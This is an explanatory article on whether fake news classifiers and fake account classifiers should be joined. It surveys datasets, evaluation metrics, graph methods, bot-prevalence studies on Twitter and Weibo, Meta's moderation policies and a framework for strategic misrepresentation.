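# Detecting fake news and fake accounts together: the case for a joint framework and how to test it

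## What the two kinds of classifier predict, and why they were built apart

Engineers treat both fake news detection and fake account detection as classification, in which a program takes in a description of an item and returns a label, usually with a probability attached. A content classifier uses information such as the words of an article to predict whether a post or article is false. An account classifier uses information such as a social media account's activity to predict whether the account is automated or inauthentic, meaning that it misstates who or what runs it.

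Fake news and fake accounts appear on the same platforms and often in the same campaigns, since anyone who wants to spread a false story can open a few hundred accounts to push it. Yet different people have mostly worked on the two problems, using different data. A joint system is any design in which judgements of posts and accounts inform each other. It can be as simple as scoring accounts and passing the scores to a content classifier, or as elaborate as one model that classifies both posts and accounts.

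### False stories, fake accounts and bots

"Fake news" has no agreed definition. Shu, Sliva and colleagues (2017), in the early survey *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, defined it narrowly as "a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false". That excludes satire, honest mistakes and conspiracy theories that nobody can check. Zhou and Zafarani (2020), in *A Survey of Fake News*, added a broad definition under which fake news is simply false news, and news includes claims, speeches and posts about public figures and organisations. They did so because datasets record whether a statement is true but seldom what its author intended, which is hard to establish. In practice, fake news therefore means false or misleading content presented as news, and in any given dataset it means whatever the chosen fact-checker or moderator marked as false.

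The terms for accounts are used less consistently. An inauthentic account, or fake profile, misstates who or what runs it. A social bot is an account run wholly or partly by software, and one run jointly by a person and a program is called a cyborg. A sockpuppet is an extra identity that someone operates while posing as somebody else, for instance to applaud their own posts. A troll is a human user who sets out to disrupt or provoke, and paid trolls do it for an employer, typically behind invented personas. Fake followers are accounts that vendors sell in bulk to inflate a customer's audience. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reports prices as low as $12 per thousand. Security researchers also use "Sybil" for one of many identities under a single controller. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) points out that many papers treat several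 of these words as synonyms. This blurs three properties that don't always occur together.

| Account | Automated? | Inauthentic? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert service that declares itself a bot | Yes | No | No |
| Dissident posing as a foreign student to avoid arrest | No | Yes | No |
| Paid troll posing as a local voter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Politician who knowingly posts false stories under their own name | No | No | Yes |
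| Program posing as a person to spread a hoax | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An account classifier trained on bot labels detects automation. Even if it works perfectly, it will flag the earthquake service but not the paid troll. The earthquake service is not unusual, since *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists news aggregation and customer service among the ordinary uses of bots. Still, it is understandable that automation became confused with harm. According to a classification that Cresci reports, most known bots are either harmless and don't try to look human, or harmful and try hard to. Because the harmless ones are easy to spot, researchers concentrated on the others, and "bot" came to mean an account that is automated, harmful and made to look human.

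### The two tasks side by side

A few datasets are widely used to study fake news content. LIAR contains about 12,800 short statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact graded on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". BuzzFeedNews contains 1,627 articles that nine news outlets posted on Facebook around the 2016 US election, which five journalists checked claim by claim. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) links fact-checked articles to the Twitter activity around them. For fake accounts, researchers have relied on collections of fake followers and spambots that Cresci and others gathered, and later on TwiBot-22, a large set of labelled Twitter accounts.

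| | Content classifier | Account classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A post, claim or article | An account, or a group of accounts |
| Source of labels | Fact-checkers, journalists, sometimes crowd workers | Human annotators, platform removals, vendors of fake followers |
| Typical inputs | Headline, text, images, publisher; sometimes replies and reposts | Profile, posts, posting times, links to other accounts; inside a platform, also IP addresses |
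| Common datasets | LIAR, BuzzFeedNews, FakeNewsNet | Fake follower and spambot collections, TwiBot-22 |
| Time before a decision | Short: a warning is worth most before the story spreads | Anything from the moment of sign-up to months of activity |

The last row matters because evidence about accounts and evidence about stories arrive at different times. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan distinguish three moments for catching a fake account. At registration, a platform may notice a batch of sign-ups from one IP address. Shortly afterwards, it may notice that strangers reject nearly all of a newcomer's friend requests. Later still, it has a long record of posts and connections, but the remaining fakes are those that passed the earlier checks. For a news story, reposts and replies are informative, but waiting for them lets more people read the story. Much of the appeal of a joint system is that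 the accounts posting the story may have been active for years, so a platform can have plenty of evidence about the poster when it has almost none about the story's spread.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake. A classifier flags 600, and 400 of those really are fake. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake: 400/600, or 0.67. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the classifier flagged: 400/500, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

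$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = 2\cdot\frac{0.67\times 0.80}{0.67+0.80}\approx 0.73$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A classifier that flags only the three accounts it scores highest would have excellent precision but very low recall, and therefore a low F1.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97% in this example, but a program that flags nobody gets 95% because only 5% of the accounts are fake. The share of cases that belong to the class sought is called the base rate. Researchers often report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The classifier in the example has an F1 of 0.98 on authentic accounts and so a macro-F1 of about 0.86, while the program that flags nobody gets 0.49. All of these measures work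 the same way for articles, with "false" in place of "fake".

### Graphs, and one step of a graph neural network

Both kinds of classifier can use information about who is connected to whom. In the social graph, each node is an account, and each edge links two accounts through a follow, reply, mention or repost. A propagation tree records how a single story spread from one source post, including who reposted or replied to whom and when. If Ana posts a story, Bo and Cy repost it from her, and Dee reposts it from Cy, the tree has Ana at the root and Dee two steps down.

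Researchers often have to reconstruct such paths. A common rule, given in a 2017 survey by Shu and colleagues, is to draw a path from one user to another if the second follows the first and posted the story later. The path is a guess, since the second user may have seen the story elsewhere.

A graph neural network is a model that updates each node's description from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. One common form of the update is

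$$h_v^{(k+1)}=\sigma\!\left(W_1\,h_v^{(k)}+W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list of numbers that describes node $v$ after $k$ steps, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each step weights the node's own description and the average of its neighbours' descriptions, then adds the two.

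Take three accounts. Ana has links to Bo and to Cy, who have no link to each other. Let each description be a single number, a suspicion score computed from the profile alone: 0.2 for Ana, 0.9 for Bo, 0.7 for Cy. Set both weights to 0.5. After one step:

- Ana: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.50
- Bo: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55
- Cy: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

A second step brings Bo to 0.525, which partly reflects Cy's original score, passed to Bo through Ana. Each extra layer widens the neighbourhood by one link. A real network uses long lists of numbers and learns the weights from labelled examples. On a heterogeneous graph, where nodes may be accounts, posts or publishers, it can keep separate weights for each kind of link. Many joint designs use these networks because a post and its author can be neighbours in the graph.

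Ana's score has more than doubled, although her own conduct has not changed. The step has helped detect a fake account if she belongs to a ring of them, but it has wrongly made her look suspicious if she is a reporter who follows such accounts for work.

### Two research communities

Content classifiers grew out of language processing. Some builders asked whether lies are written differently from truth, an idea with roots in forensic psychology. The Undeutsch hypothesis, which Zhou and Zafarani list among the theories behind the field, holds that statements drawn from experience differ in style and quality from invented ones. Others tried to check claims against databases of known facts. Few used data about the people sharing the news. In 2017, Shu and colleagues found so few fake news detectors based on social context that they added methods for detecting rumours to that part of their survey.

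Account classifiers came from security. SybilGuard and SybilLimit were early methods designed for peer-to-peer networks, where one attacker can pose as many machines. Both assume that an attacker can link fake accounts to each other at will but that real people accept few of them, so only a few edges connect the fake region to the real one. SybilRank applied this idea to social networks. It starts short random walks from accounts known to be real and ranks every other account by how often the walks land there, treating accounts they rarely reach as suspect. Its update step resembles the neural network step above, with fixed weights instead of learned ones. The assumption that few edges connect fake and real accounts does not always hold. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a large study of the Chinese network Renren in which fake accounts were mixed in with real users instead of forming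 a separate region.

No step in that lineage requires checking whether a post is true. Researchers also kept to the methods of their own field. Cresci classified 236 bot detectors published since 2010 and found that every method based purely on the text of posts judged accounts one at a time from labelled examples, while methods based on networks mostly looked for suspicious groups, often without labels. Text methods that search for groups without labels were almost unexplored. He writes that even researchers who studied accounts had fought bots, cyborgs, trolls and colluding humans "separately". Given these divisions, it is not surprising that research on accounts was also separate from research on whether their posts were true.

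### Labels that come from different places

A fact-checker's verdict concerns a claim and normally comes with published reasons that others can inspect. Verdicts are expensive, so dataset builders take shortcuts. For entertainment news, the FakeNewsNet team used the site GossipCop, which scores stories from 0 to 10, and counted every story under 5 as fake. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories fell under 5, so the team had to find true stories elsewhere and labeled every article from the outlet E! Online as real. Such shortcuts can distort a test, but the labels are still about content.

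Accounts usually have no published verdict to copy, so researchers ask people to judge profiles, which people do badly. In an experiment that Cresci recounts, hundreds of technically experienced users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Platforms' removals are no better guide, since the same research found that they had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer. Some studies treat any account that later disappears as fake, although real people close accounts too and convincing fakes can last for years. The most reliable labels come from buying fake accounts. Cresci and colleagues bought some 3,000 fake followers from vendors, so they knew the accounts were fake. But bought followers are crude fakes that don't need to post anything, so they are of little use for studying who spreads false news.

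The two sets of labels rarely cover the same events, because fact-checkers pick claims that seem worth checking, while bot researchers pick accounts from vendors, spam campaigns or samples of users. Shu and colleagues compared FakeNewsNet with six earlier collections by whether each had text, images, users, posts, responses, network, places and times, but not by whether anyone had labelled the accounts. FakeNewsNet stores profiles of the users who shared each story without labelling any of them as bots or humans. TwiBot-22 has those account labels but none for whether the news being shared is true. MisBot, a later collection from the Chinese platform Weibo, is rare in having both kinds of label. Researchers train on the labels that exist, and for most of the field's history that meant working on one task or the other.

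### Different rules on the platforms

Platforms' rules also treat fake news and fake accounts separately. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the account rules target deception about who is speaking. In 2019 Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, reported in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the company had taken down over 50 networks in a year for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies "agnostic of content or ideology", and when Meta identifies a network it removes the fake accounts, pages and groups involved. An earlier version covered coordinated operations only if they primarily sought to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so the rule depends even less on what an account posts.

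False content falls under a separate policy with a very different tone. Meta's *Misinformation* explains that the company cannot write a comprehensive list of what it prohibits, because the world changes and people can believe false things in good faith. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the company removes misinformation only "in limited cases". Otherwise, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, content that outside fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false usually gets a warning label and reaches fewer people. Meta therefore generally leaves false posts up, although it removes fake accounts that belong to a network.

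Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate short notes on posts. Elsewhere Meta continued to rely on certified independent fact-checkers. Meta's *Community Notes* states that the community, and no longer Meta or its partners, decides what gets rated or written. In September 2026 Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta was hinting at an end to its work with fact-checkers. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board urged it to keep both systems.

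This changes the supply of labels for training classifiers. A note appears only if raters from opposing political camps agree on it, so the absence of a note is poor evidence that a post is true. Notes are also scarce. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, uses Meta's figures (more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes) to calculate a rate of 0.036 notes per contributor. On Instagram, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A dataset built from notes would leave most of those posts unmarked, and a careless builder would label them "true". Meanwhile, the account rules remained in place under their own policy.

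### Early calls to join them

Researchers saw the connection well before they did much about it. In their 2017 survey, Shu and colleagues listed spammer and bot detection as a "related area" and suggested that its methods could improve fake news detection by identifying malicious accounts. They also complained that existing content classifiers used general profile features, such as account age and follower counts, without distinguishing types of account. They were mainly interested in how account detection could help news detection, rather than the reverse.

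A year later, in the FakeNewsNet paper, Shu and colleagues proposed exploring the "mutual benefits" of the two tasks and offered some evidence. They randomly selected 10,000 users who had posted fake or real stories and used Botometer to score how bot-like each Twitter account was. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 22% of the users who shared fake news counted as bots, compared with about 9% of those who shared real news.

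That difference is real, but it is only modest evidence about any one story. If a story is equally likely to be true or false and Botometer flags one account that shared it, the chance that the story is false rises to 22/(22+9), or 71%. If Botometer does not flag the account, the chance falls only to 78/(78+91), or 46%. Results from many sharers would give stronger evidence, though less than multiplying the likelihood ratios would suggest, because accounts in one campaign behave alike. The percentages also compare only Botometer's output on two groups of users. Botometer makes mistakes, and nobody had checked these accounts by other means.

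The same paper reports a small experiment on whether social information helps a content classifier. On the PolitiFact stories, a model that used only text reached an accuracy of 0.654, one that used only the timing of user engagement reached 0.667, and one that combined the two reached 0.691. These scores are exactly what a test set of 81 articles would produce. If the test set was that size, the combined model classified only three more articles correctly than the text model. On the GossipCop stories, the two models tied at 0.689. None of the models used a judgement about whether the accounts were fake, so the experiment supports the proposal only indirectly.

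### The case for keeping them apart

Inertia explains much of the separation, but there are also reasonable arguments for it. Separate labels are simpler to produce. A fact-checker can rule on a claim without knowing who runs the account that posted it, and an investigator can document a network of fake accounts without deciding whether its slogans are true, a question that makes little sense for many slogans. A joint dataset needs both kinds of expertise on the same events, and errors in the account labels can lead to errors in judging the content.

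Separate scores also make accountability clearer. A user can answer a warning label on a post with evidence about the claim, and the loss of an account with evidence of identity. If a single score mixes the two judgements, it is hard to know what would count as a defence.

The most serious worry is that a content classifier that relies heavily on account signals will penalize true speech. Fake accounts post many things that are not false, and Cresci notes that modern bots scatter a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. Such a classifier will tend to rate the neutral posts as less credible because of who posted them, and to miss a false story from a respectable user. The second mistake would be common if the FakeNewsNet figures are roughly right, because they show that 78% of the users who shared fake news did not look like bots. The risk also extends beyond people who run fake accounts.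 Cresci warns that groups of highly coordinated humans can look automated, which could describe any well-run protest, and the dissident with the borrowed identity would be penalized for true posts because of the false name.

These objections seem close to decisive if a score alone can hide a post. They are much weaker if account evidence only moves a story up the queue for a human fact-checker, who still bases the verdict on the claim.

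## Checking how far false content and fake accounts overlap

Authentic and fake accounts both post true and false stories. A joint system helps only if knowing one label makes the other easier to predict. If fake accounts shared true and false stories in the same proportions as everyone else, knowing that an account was fake would not help us judge its posts.

| | Authentic account | Inauthentic account |
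|---|---|---|
| True post | A newspaper's automated feed, openly run by the newspaper | Bots on Weibo, probably including bought fan accounts, that spread genuine news |
| False post | Celebrities with verified accounts who spread false claims about COVID-19 | An apparent bot that mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false story about illegal votes |

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) gives the apparent bot as an example of how bots target influential people. It also mentions the automated feeds of mainstream media, which don't impersonate anyone. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* cites evidence that verified Twitter users, often celebrities, wrote and passed on false claims about COVID-19. The Weibo bots come from the MisBot dataset, whose labelling rules define bots to include the fan accounts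 that celebrities buy to look popular.

The strength of the link between the two labels can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which compares how common bots are around false posts and around true ones:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{bot}\mid\text{false post})}{P(\text{bot}\mid\text{true post})}$$

Finding that one of a post's sharers is a bot multiplies the odds that the post is false by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The FakeNewsNet figures of 22% and 9% give a ratio of 2.4. The calculation needs both percentages. If bots make up 30% of the accounts reposting false stories, that doesn't help identify a false story unless bots make up a different share of the accounts reposting true ones.

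All the studies below count bots, which are an imperfect stand-in for inauthentic accounts, and they rely on detectors that make mistakes.

### Two Twitter studies that seem to disagree

Shao and colleagues collected every public tweet that linked to any of 120 low-credibility websites between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017. The collection contained 13.6 million tweets linking to about 390,000 articles. The researchers used a Botometer score of 0.5 as the cut-off for classifying accounts as bots. In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, 6% were bots, but they posted 31% of the tweets. The average bot therefore posted about seven times as many of these links as the average human. Among the most active accounts, 33% were bots.

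Shao and colleagues also took the 1,000 most viral articles and looked at who shared each one in the hour after it first appeared on Twitter. Bots were more common in the first few seconds than later. Humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots almost as much as they retweeted each other. They concluded that curbing bots might be an effective way to slow the spread of such content.

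In the same year, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online*. They traced stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged, following about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets) involving some 3 million people between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread farther and faster than true ones. To see whether bots were responsible, they compared the cascades with and without accounts that scored 0.5 or more on BotOrNot, the earlier name of Botometer. According to the paper's supplement, removing bots cut the average size of a cascade (on a logarithmic scale) by 26% for false stories and 24% for true ones. The difference between true and false stories remained, so they attributed it to humans.

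The effect differed more between false and true cascades at other settings. With the cut-off lowered to 0.4, removing the flagged accounts shrank false cascades by 58% and true ones by 44%, but that setting flags 27% of all accounts, which must include many humans. With a different detector, true cascades shrank more than false ones (37% against 30%).

Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams labelled content. Shao and colleagues labelled sources, so every article from a listed website counted as low-credibility, including satire. They argued that nobody could fact-check millions of articles, and they could verify fewer than 15% of the sample they examined. Vosoughi and colleagues labelled individual claims. They rejected source labels because Americans on the left and right disagree about which outlets are reliable, and because they found no correlation between public trust in an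 outlet and how many of its fact-checked stories were true.

Labeling articles by their source can change how large a role bots appear to play. Someone who wants to promote a website can have software post everything it publishes. If the site is rated low-credibility, all of those posts count as bots spreading low-credibility content, even when the article is accurate. Detecting bots would then mainly help identify the publisher, which is easier to do with a list of web domains. Source labels don't always produce a large gap in bot scores, however. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, the median daily bot score was 0.25 for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 0.22 for vaccine tweets overall.

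The teams also looked at different stages of a story's spread. Bots can be prominent in the first seconds yet have little effect on how much farther a false story eventually spreads than a true one. The early stage may matter more for detection, because a platform has little other evidence then. Shao and colleagues also argue that the other team's analysis missed bots that amplify a story by making a new post with a link that a human had already shared.

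A joint system only requires bots to appear more often around false news, whether or not they cause it to spread. Shao and colleagues don't establish whether they do, because they compared low-credibility articles with articles by fact-checkers and left open whether bots promote reputable news in the same way. Vosoughi and colleagues compared true and false news, and found that bots made up 14.0% of the accounts in false cascades and 10.0% of those in true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. With the other bot detector, the shares were 11.9% and 10.2%, a ratio of about 1.2. So bots were slightly more common around false stories, even though they boosted true and false stories about equally.

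### How MisBot labels posts and accounts

*How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces MisBot, a dataset of 27,809 Weibo posts with labels for many of the accounts that spread them.

The 11,393 false posts, published between April 2018 and April 2024, come from Weibo's management centre, where moderators or police publish rulings with short explanations. Posts about real events can also be ruled false. One flagged post said a child had "recently" cut off a woman's hair in a barber shop, but this had happened in May 2023.

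To collect true posts, the team extracted names and key phrases from the false ones, kept the 1,961 that were common enough to be useful, and searched for them in posts from eight verified news accounts and in Weibo's trending posts. The news accounts supplied 8,317 posts and the trending posts another 8,099. Because the true and false posts cover similar subjects, a classifier can't succeed just by learning which names appear in hoaxes. The team assumed the trending posts were true, without checking each one, because they were a month old and moderators would have had time to catch false ones.

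Labelling the accounts took more steps:

1. The team drew 100,000 random Weibo accounts and recruited 315 people to judge them. Each also judged 20 easy test accounts, and the 300 people who got more than 80% of those right counted as reliable.
2. Three reliable annotators judged each account, and the majority decided. Signs of a bot included heavy advertising, repeated identical posts, endless reposting, devotion to one celebrity, and large amounts of "unverified and negative information". The guidelines told annotators who were unsure to trust their first impression.
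3. The team kept the 48,536 accounts with more than five posts of reasonable length. Of these, 18,132 were bots according to the annotators.
4. They trained eleven detectors on these labels, kept the four that reached 80% accuracy, and averaged their calibrated probabilities. The combination was right on 85% of test accounts.
5. They applied it to the 411,635 active accounts among the 952,955 that had reposted, commented on or liked the posts in the dataset.

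The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three students who judged whether rumours were true for Vosoughi and colleagues reached 0.88. People find it much harder to agree on who is a bot than on what is false. As a final check, an expert judged 50 accounts that the detectors had labelled as bots and 50 labelled as genuine. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two judges, was 0.74, which for an even split like this means that the expert and the detectors agreed on 87 of the 100 accounts.

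The account labels also depend partly on content. One sign of a bot is posting unverified information, and all four detectors use the account's posts. This should make bots look more closely tied to misinformation than they are.

### The bot shares, and what one bot is worth as evidence

Despite that, Wan and colleagues found slightly more bots around true posts.

| Accounts | Active | Bots | Share of bots |
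|---|---|---|---|
| Published misinformation | 3,799 | 767 | 20.19% |
| Took part in spreading misinformation | 95,360 | 13,020 | 13.65% |
| Took part in spreading real information | 325,414 | 54,253 | 16.67% |
| All active accounts in MisBot | 411,635 | 65,749 | 15.97% |

They also calculated the share of bots for each post and averaged the results. By this measure, bots made up 29.3% of the accounts that reposted misinformation and 31.1% of those that reposted real information. Among commenters, the shares were 10.9% for misinformation and 14.7% for real information. The paper's introduction quotes the 29.3% without the 31.1%, which makes it sound like evidence that bots favour false stories.

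Suppose a post is equally likely to be true or false, so that the odds of falsehood are 1, and one of the active accounts that spread it turns out to be a bot. Using the shares for all participants, the new odds are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.1365}{0.1667}\approx 0.82$$

and the probability of falsehood is 0.82/(1 + 0.82), or about 45%. The bot has made the post look a little more trustworthy. If the account is not a bot, the probability rises to 51%.

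The same calculation for each of the comparisons gives very different results:

| Study | Bots, false | Bots, true | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, Twitter | 22% | 9% | 2.4 | 71% |
| Vosoughi and colleagues, Twitter | 14.0% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Vosoughi and colleagues, other detector | 11.9% | 10.2% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Wan and colleagues, Weibo, all participants | 13.65% | 16.67% | 0.82 | 45% |
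| Wan and colleagues, reposters | 29.3% | 31.1% | 0.94 | 49% |
| Wan and colleagues, commenters | 10.9% | 14.7% | 0.74 | 43% |

A classifier that learned from FakeNewsNet to distrust stories shared by bots would be moving its scores in the wrong direction on MisBot.

Even many accounts together give only weak evidence of whether a post is false. Suppose 100 active accounts spread a post and 14 of them are bots, close to the average for misinformation. If each account counted as independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 and the probability that the post is false would be 57%. With 17 bots, close to the average for real information, that probability would be 39%. But the number of bots in a group of 100 typically varies by three or four through chance, so many true posts would have 14 bots and many false ones 17.

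### Why true posts may have attracted more bots

The way the team chose true posts could explain the result. The eight news accounts have between 3.3 million and 137 million followers, and trending posts are popular by definition. False posts only had to attract the attention of a moderator or the police. The dataset has about 46 distinct participating accounts per true post and about 20 per false post.

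Many of MisBot's bots would be expected to gather around popular posts. Advertising accounts need an audience, accounts that repost indiscriminately will mostly repost what is popular, and bought fans follow celebrity news. The higher share of bots around true posts may therefore reflect the posts' popularity and have little to do with their truth. A fairer comparison would pair each false post with a true one of similar reach from an ordinary user.

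Matching by topic, which the team did attempt, also matters because the share of bots varies by topic. Cresci cites an estimate that 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots in 2017, and a study in which 71% of the users mentioning trending US stocks were probably bots. If a dataset took its false posts from stock tips and its true posts from local news, the difference in topic alone would make bots look like strong evidence that a post is false. Such a mismatch could also have affected the Twitter results, so the 2.4 from FakeNewsNet is as suspect as the 0.82 from MisBot.

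Two other features of MisBot could affect the comparison. If some trending posts were false, the two bot shares would move closer together, which could hide a difference but not reverse one. MisBot also labels only active accounts, and the effect of this is harder to assess. Well over half of the participants have no label, including any accounts that an operator opened for one campaign and barely used, which might be the most informative ones.

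### Why comments and reposts still helped

Wan and colleagues also trained a content classifier on MisBot, and it reached an F1 of 92.3%. Without what they call interaction data (the text of comments and reposts and the graph of who responded to whom), F1 fell to 77.3%. The classifier never used the bot labels, so this drop isn't evidence that knowing which accounts are bots helps detect false content.

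Without the reactions, the classifier labelled too many true posts as false. Its precision fell from 93.7% to 64.4%, while its recall rose from 91.0% to 97.3%. Reposts mattered more than comments, since removing only the reposts lowered F1 to 85.3%, while removing only the comments lowered it to 89.5%. The team kept false posts about the same event together when dividing the data for testing, so the classifier couldn't score well just by recognising a hoax it had already seen.

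Reactions can be informative even if bots are equally common under true and false posts. Comments under misinformation were angrier and more often opposed to the post. A reader who points out that a story is two years old provides a useful clue, whether or not anyone knows who runs that reader's account. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of true posts, since reposts of a news account with 100 million followers probably form a different pattern from those of an ordinary user. The classifier could be recognising the type of publisher.

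Wan and colleagues suggest that the drop fits their idea that bots behave differently around true and false posts, but their experiment can't show that. To test the idea, they would have to add the bot labels to the existing inputs and see whether the classifier improved.

Some evidence suggests that bots are more informative in some topics than in others. The team sorted the false posts into 2,270 topics and identified accounts that had helped spread at least two false posts on the same topic. In about half of the topics, none of these repeat participants were bots. In most of the others, bots were more common among repeat participants than among the remaining participants, and in many topics they made up as much as half of the repeat participants. On average, about 18% of the remaining participants were bots. A classifier might therefore learn more from an account's return to a topic than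 from its bot label alone. But the analysis covers only misinformation, and bought fans presumably also return to genuine news about the same celebrity.

### Enforcement can change the overlap

Even a well-measured likelihood ratio may become outdated. Twitter began removing malicious accounts more systematically in 2017, added measures to reduce the reach of suspicious accounts in 2018, and expanded its warning labels and other information for users in 2021. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) examines cancer misinformation before and after these changes, separating bots from humans. Most of the measures affected bots for years, but they may not have significantly deterred humans.

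If that holds more widely, a growing share of the remaining false posts comes from people. If bots disappeared equally from around true and false stories, the likelihood ratio could stay the same, but fewer false stories would have any bots to detect. Karami and colleagues cite earlier estimates of bot prevalence ranging from 0.86% to 45%. At the low end of that range, even a ratio of 2.4 would rarely affect a decision. Anyone planning a joint system would need to measure the overlap on their own platform, using recent posts and comparing true and false stories with similar topics and reach.

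## Choosing what a joint system should predict

Bots are more common around false posts in some datasets and around true posts in others, so post labels and account labels can't substitute for each other. Anyone building a joint system has to choose whether it should give separate verdicts on posts and accounts, one verdict on the combination, one verdict on a whole campaign, or a profile that describes the activity in several ways.

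### Four possible targets

The simplest choice is to keep two separate labels. The system estimates the probability that each post is false and the probability that each account is fake, and it may use evidence about one to estimate the other. This keeps the practical advantages of separate labels, but the two probabilities don't determine how likely it is that a post is false and its author is fake. Suppose a post has a 60% chance of being false and its author has a 50% chance of being fake. Multiplying gives a 30% chance of both, which is correct only if the two are independent given the evidence. Otherwise, the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

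A single label for "false post spread by fake accounts" avoids this problem because the system predicts the combination directly, but it puts other false posts among the negative examples. Take 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false, and suppose fake accounts wrote a fifth of the false ones, which is about the share of bots among active publishers of misinformation in MisBot. Only 100 posts get the positive label. The other 400 false posts are grouped with the true ones, so the classifier learns to treat hoaxes by real people the same as true posts. The label also needs a cut-off for how many of a post's reposters must be fake before it counts as "spread" by fake accounts. Bots made up about 30% of the reposters of an average post in MisBot, whether it was true or false, so a low cut-off would give most false posts the positive label. The label also leaves out fake accounts that post opinions,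 such as those that CyberScoop described, whose operators posed as Americans to join a genuine debate about data centres.

A campaign label covers a whole operation, including its accounts, posts and websites. Some evidence exists only at this level, such as 50 accounts posting in the same second when each would look unremarkable alone. But examples of campaigns are scarce. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Each may have produced thousands of posts, but posts from the same operation resemble each other, so a system can learn little from them about the next one.

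A profile records several properties separately. It takes the most labelling, but it can distinguish cases that the other targets lump together.

### The strategic misrepresentation framework

Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, propose such a profile. They argue that a focus on false content misses campaigns that mislead people about who is speaking or how many others agree. Their starting point is a "baseline representation", roughly the picture of opinions and connections that a social network would present if nobody interfered with it. Misrepresentation is anything that adds to this picture. It becomes strategic when someone distorts the picture deliberately and doesn't disclose it. To identify it, an analyst asks four questions:

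1. **Content distortion:** Do the posts lack "epistemic diligence", meaning a genuine effort to base claims on evidence, engage with competing claims and remain open to revision? A selection of true facts can fail this test.
2. **Actor distortion:** Do any accounts disguise their identity, their purpose or the fact that someone else controls them? The evidence is behaviour that wouldn't be expected from an independent human user.
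3. **Process distortion:** Do several accounts coordinate? Analysts usually look for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at nearly the same time.
4. **Covertness:** Do the people responsible withhold information that would let readers put the activity in context? Satire and open party campaigning normally pass this test.

Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations. Two of them involve no distortion of content, actors or process, and the framework rates the other 14 by how likely they are to be strategic. Ten of these are:

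| Example | Content | Actors | Process | Covert | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist promoting pseudoscience under their own name | Yes | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Users opening extra accounts to parody a wealthy person | No | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Users reacting to a divisive news event | No | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Bots amplifying careful public health information | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
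| Influencer sharing manipulated images or video | Yes | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| User posing as the other side of an argument through sockpuppets | No | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Online community manipulating a poll on another site | No | No | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Deepfake that impersonates someone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Likely |
| Botnet operating as a legion of sockpuppets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
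| Bots posting careless content in a campaign disguised as a grassroots movement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitely |

Malkamäki and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one reproduces all 14 ratings. Any activity that its organisers disclose is "unlikely" to be strategic. For covert activity, let $C$, $A$ and $P$ equal 1 if content, actors or process are distorted and 0 if not, and calculate

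$$S = C + A + 2P$$

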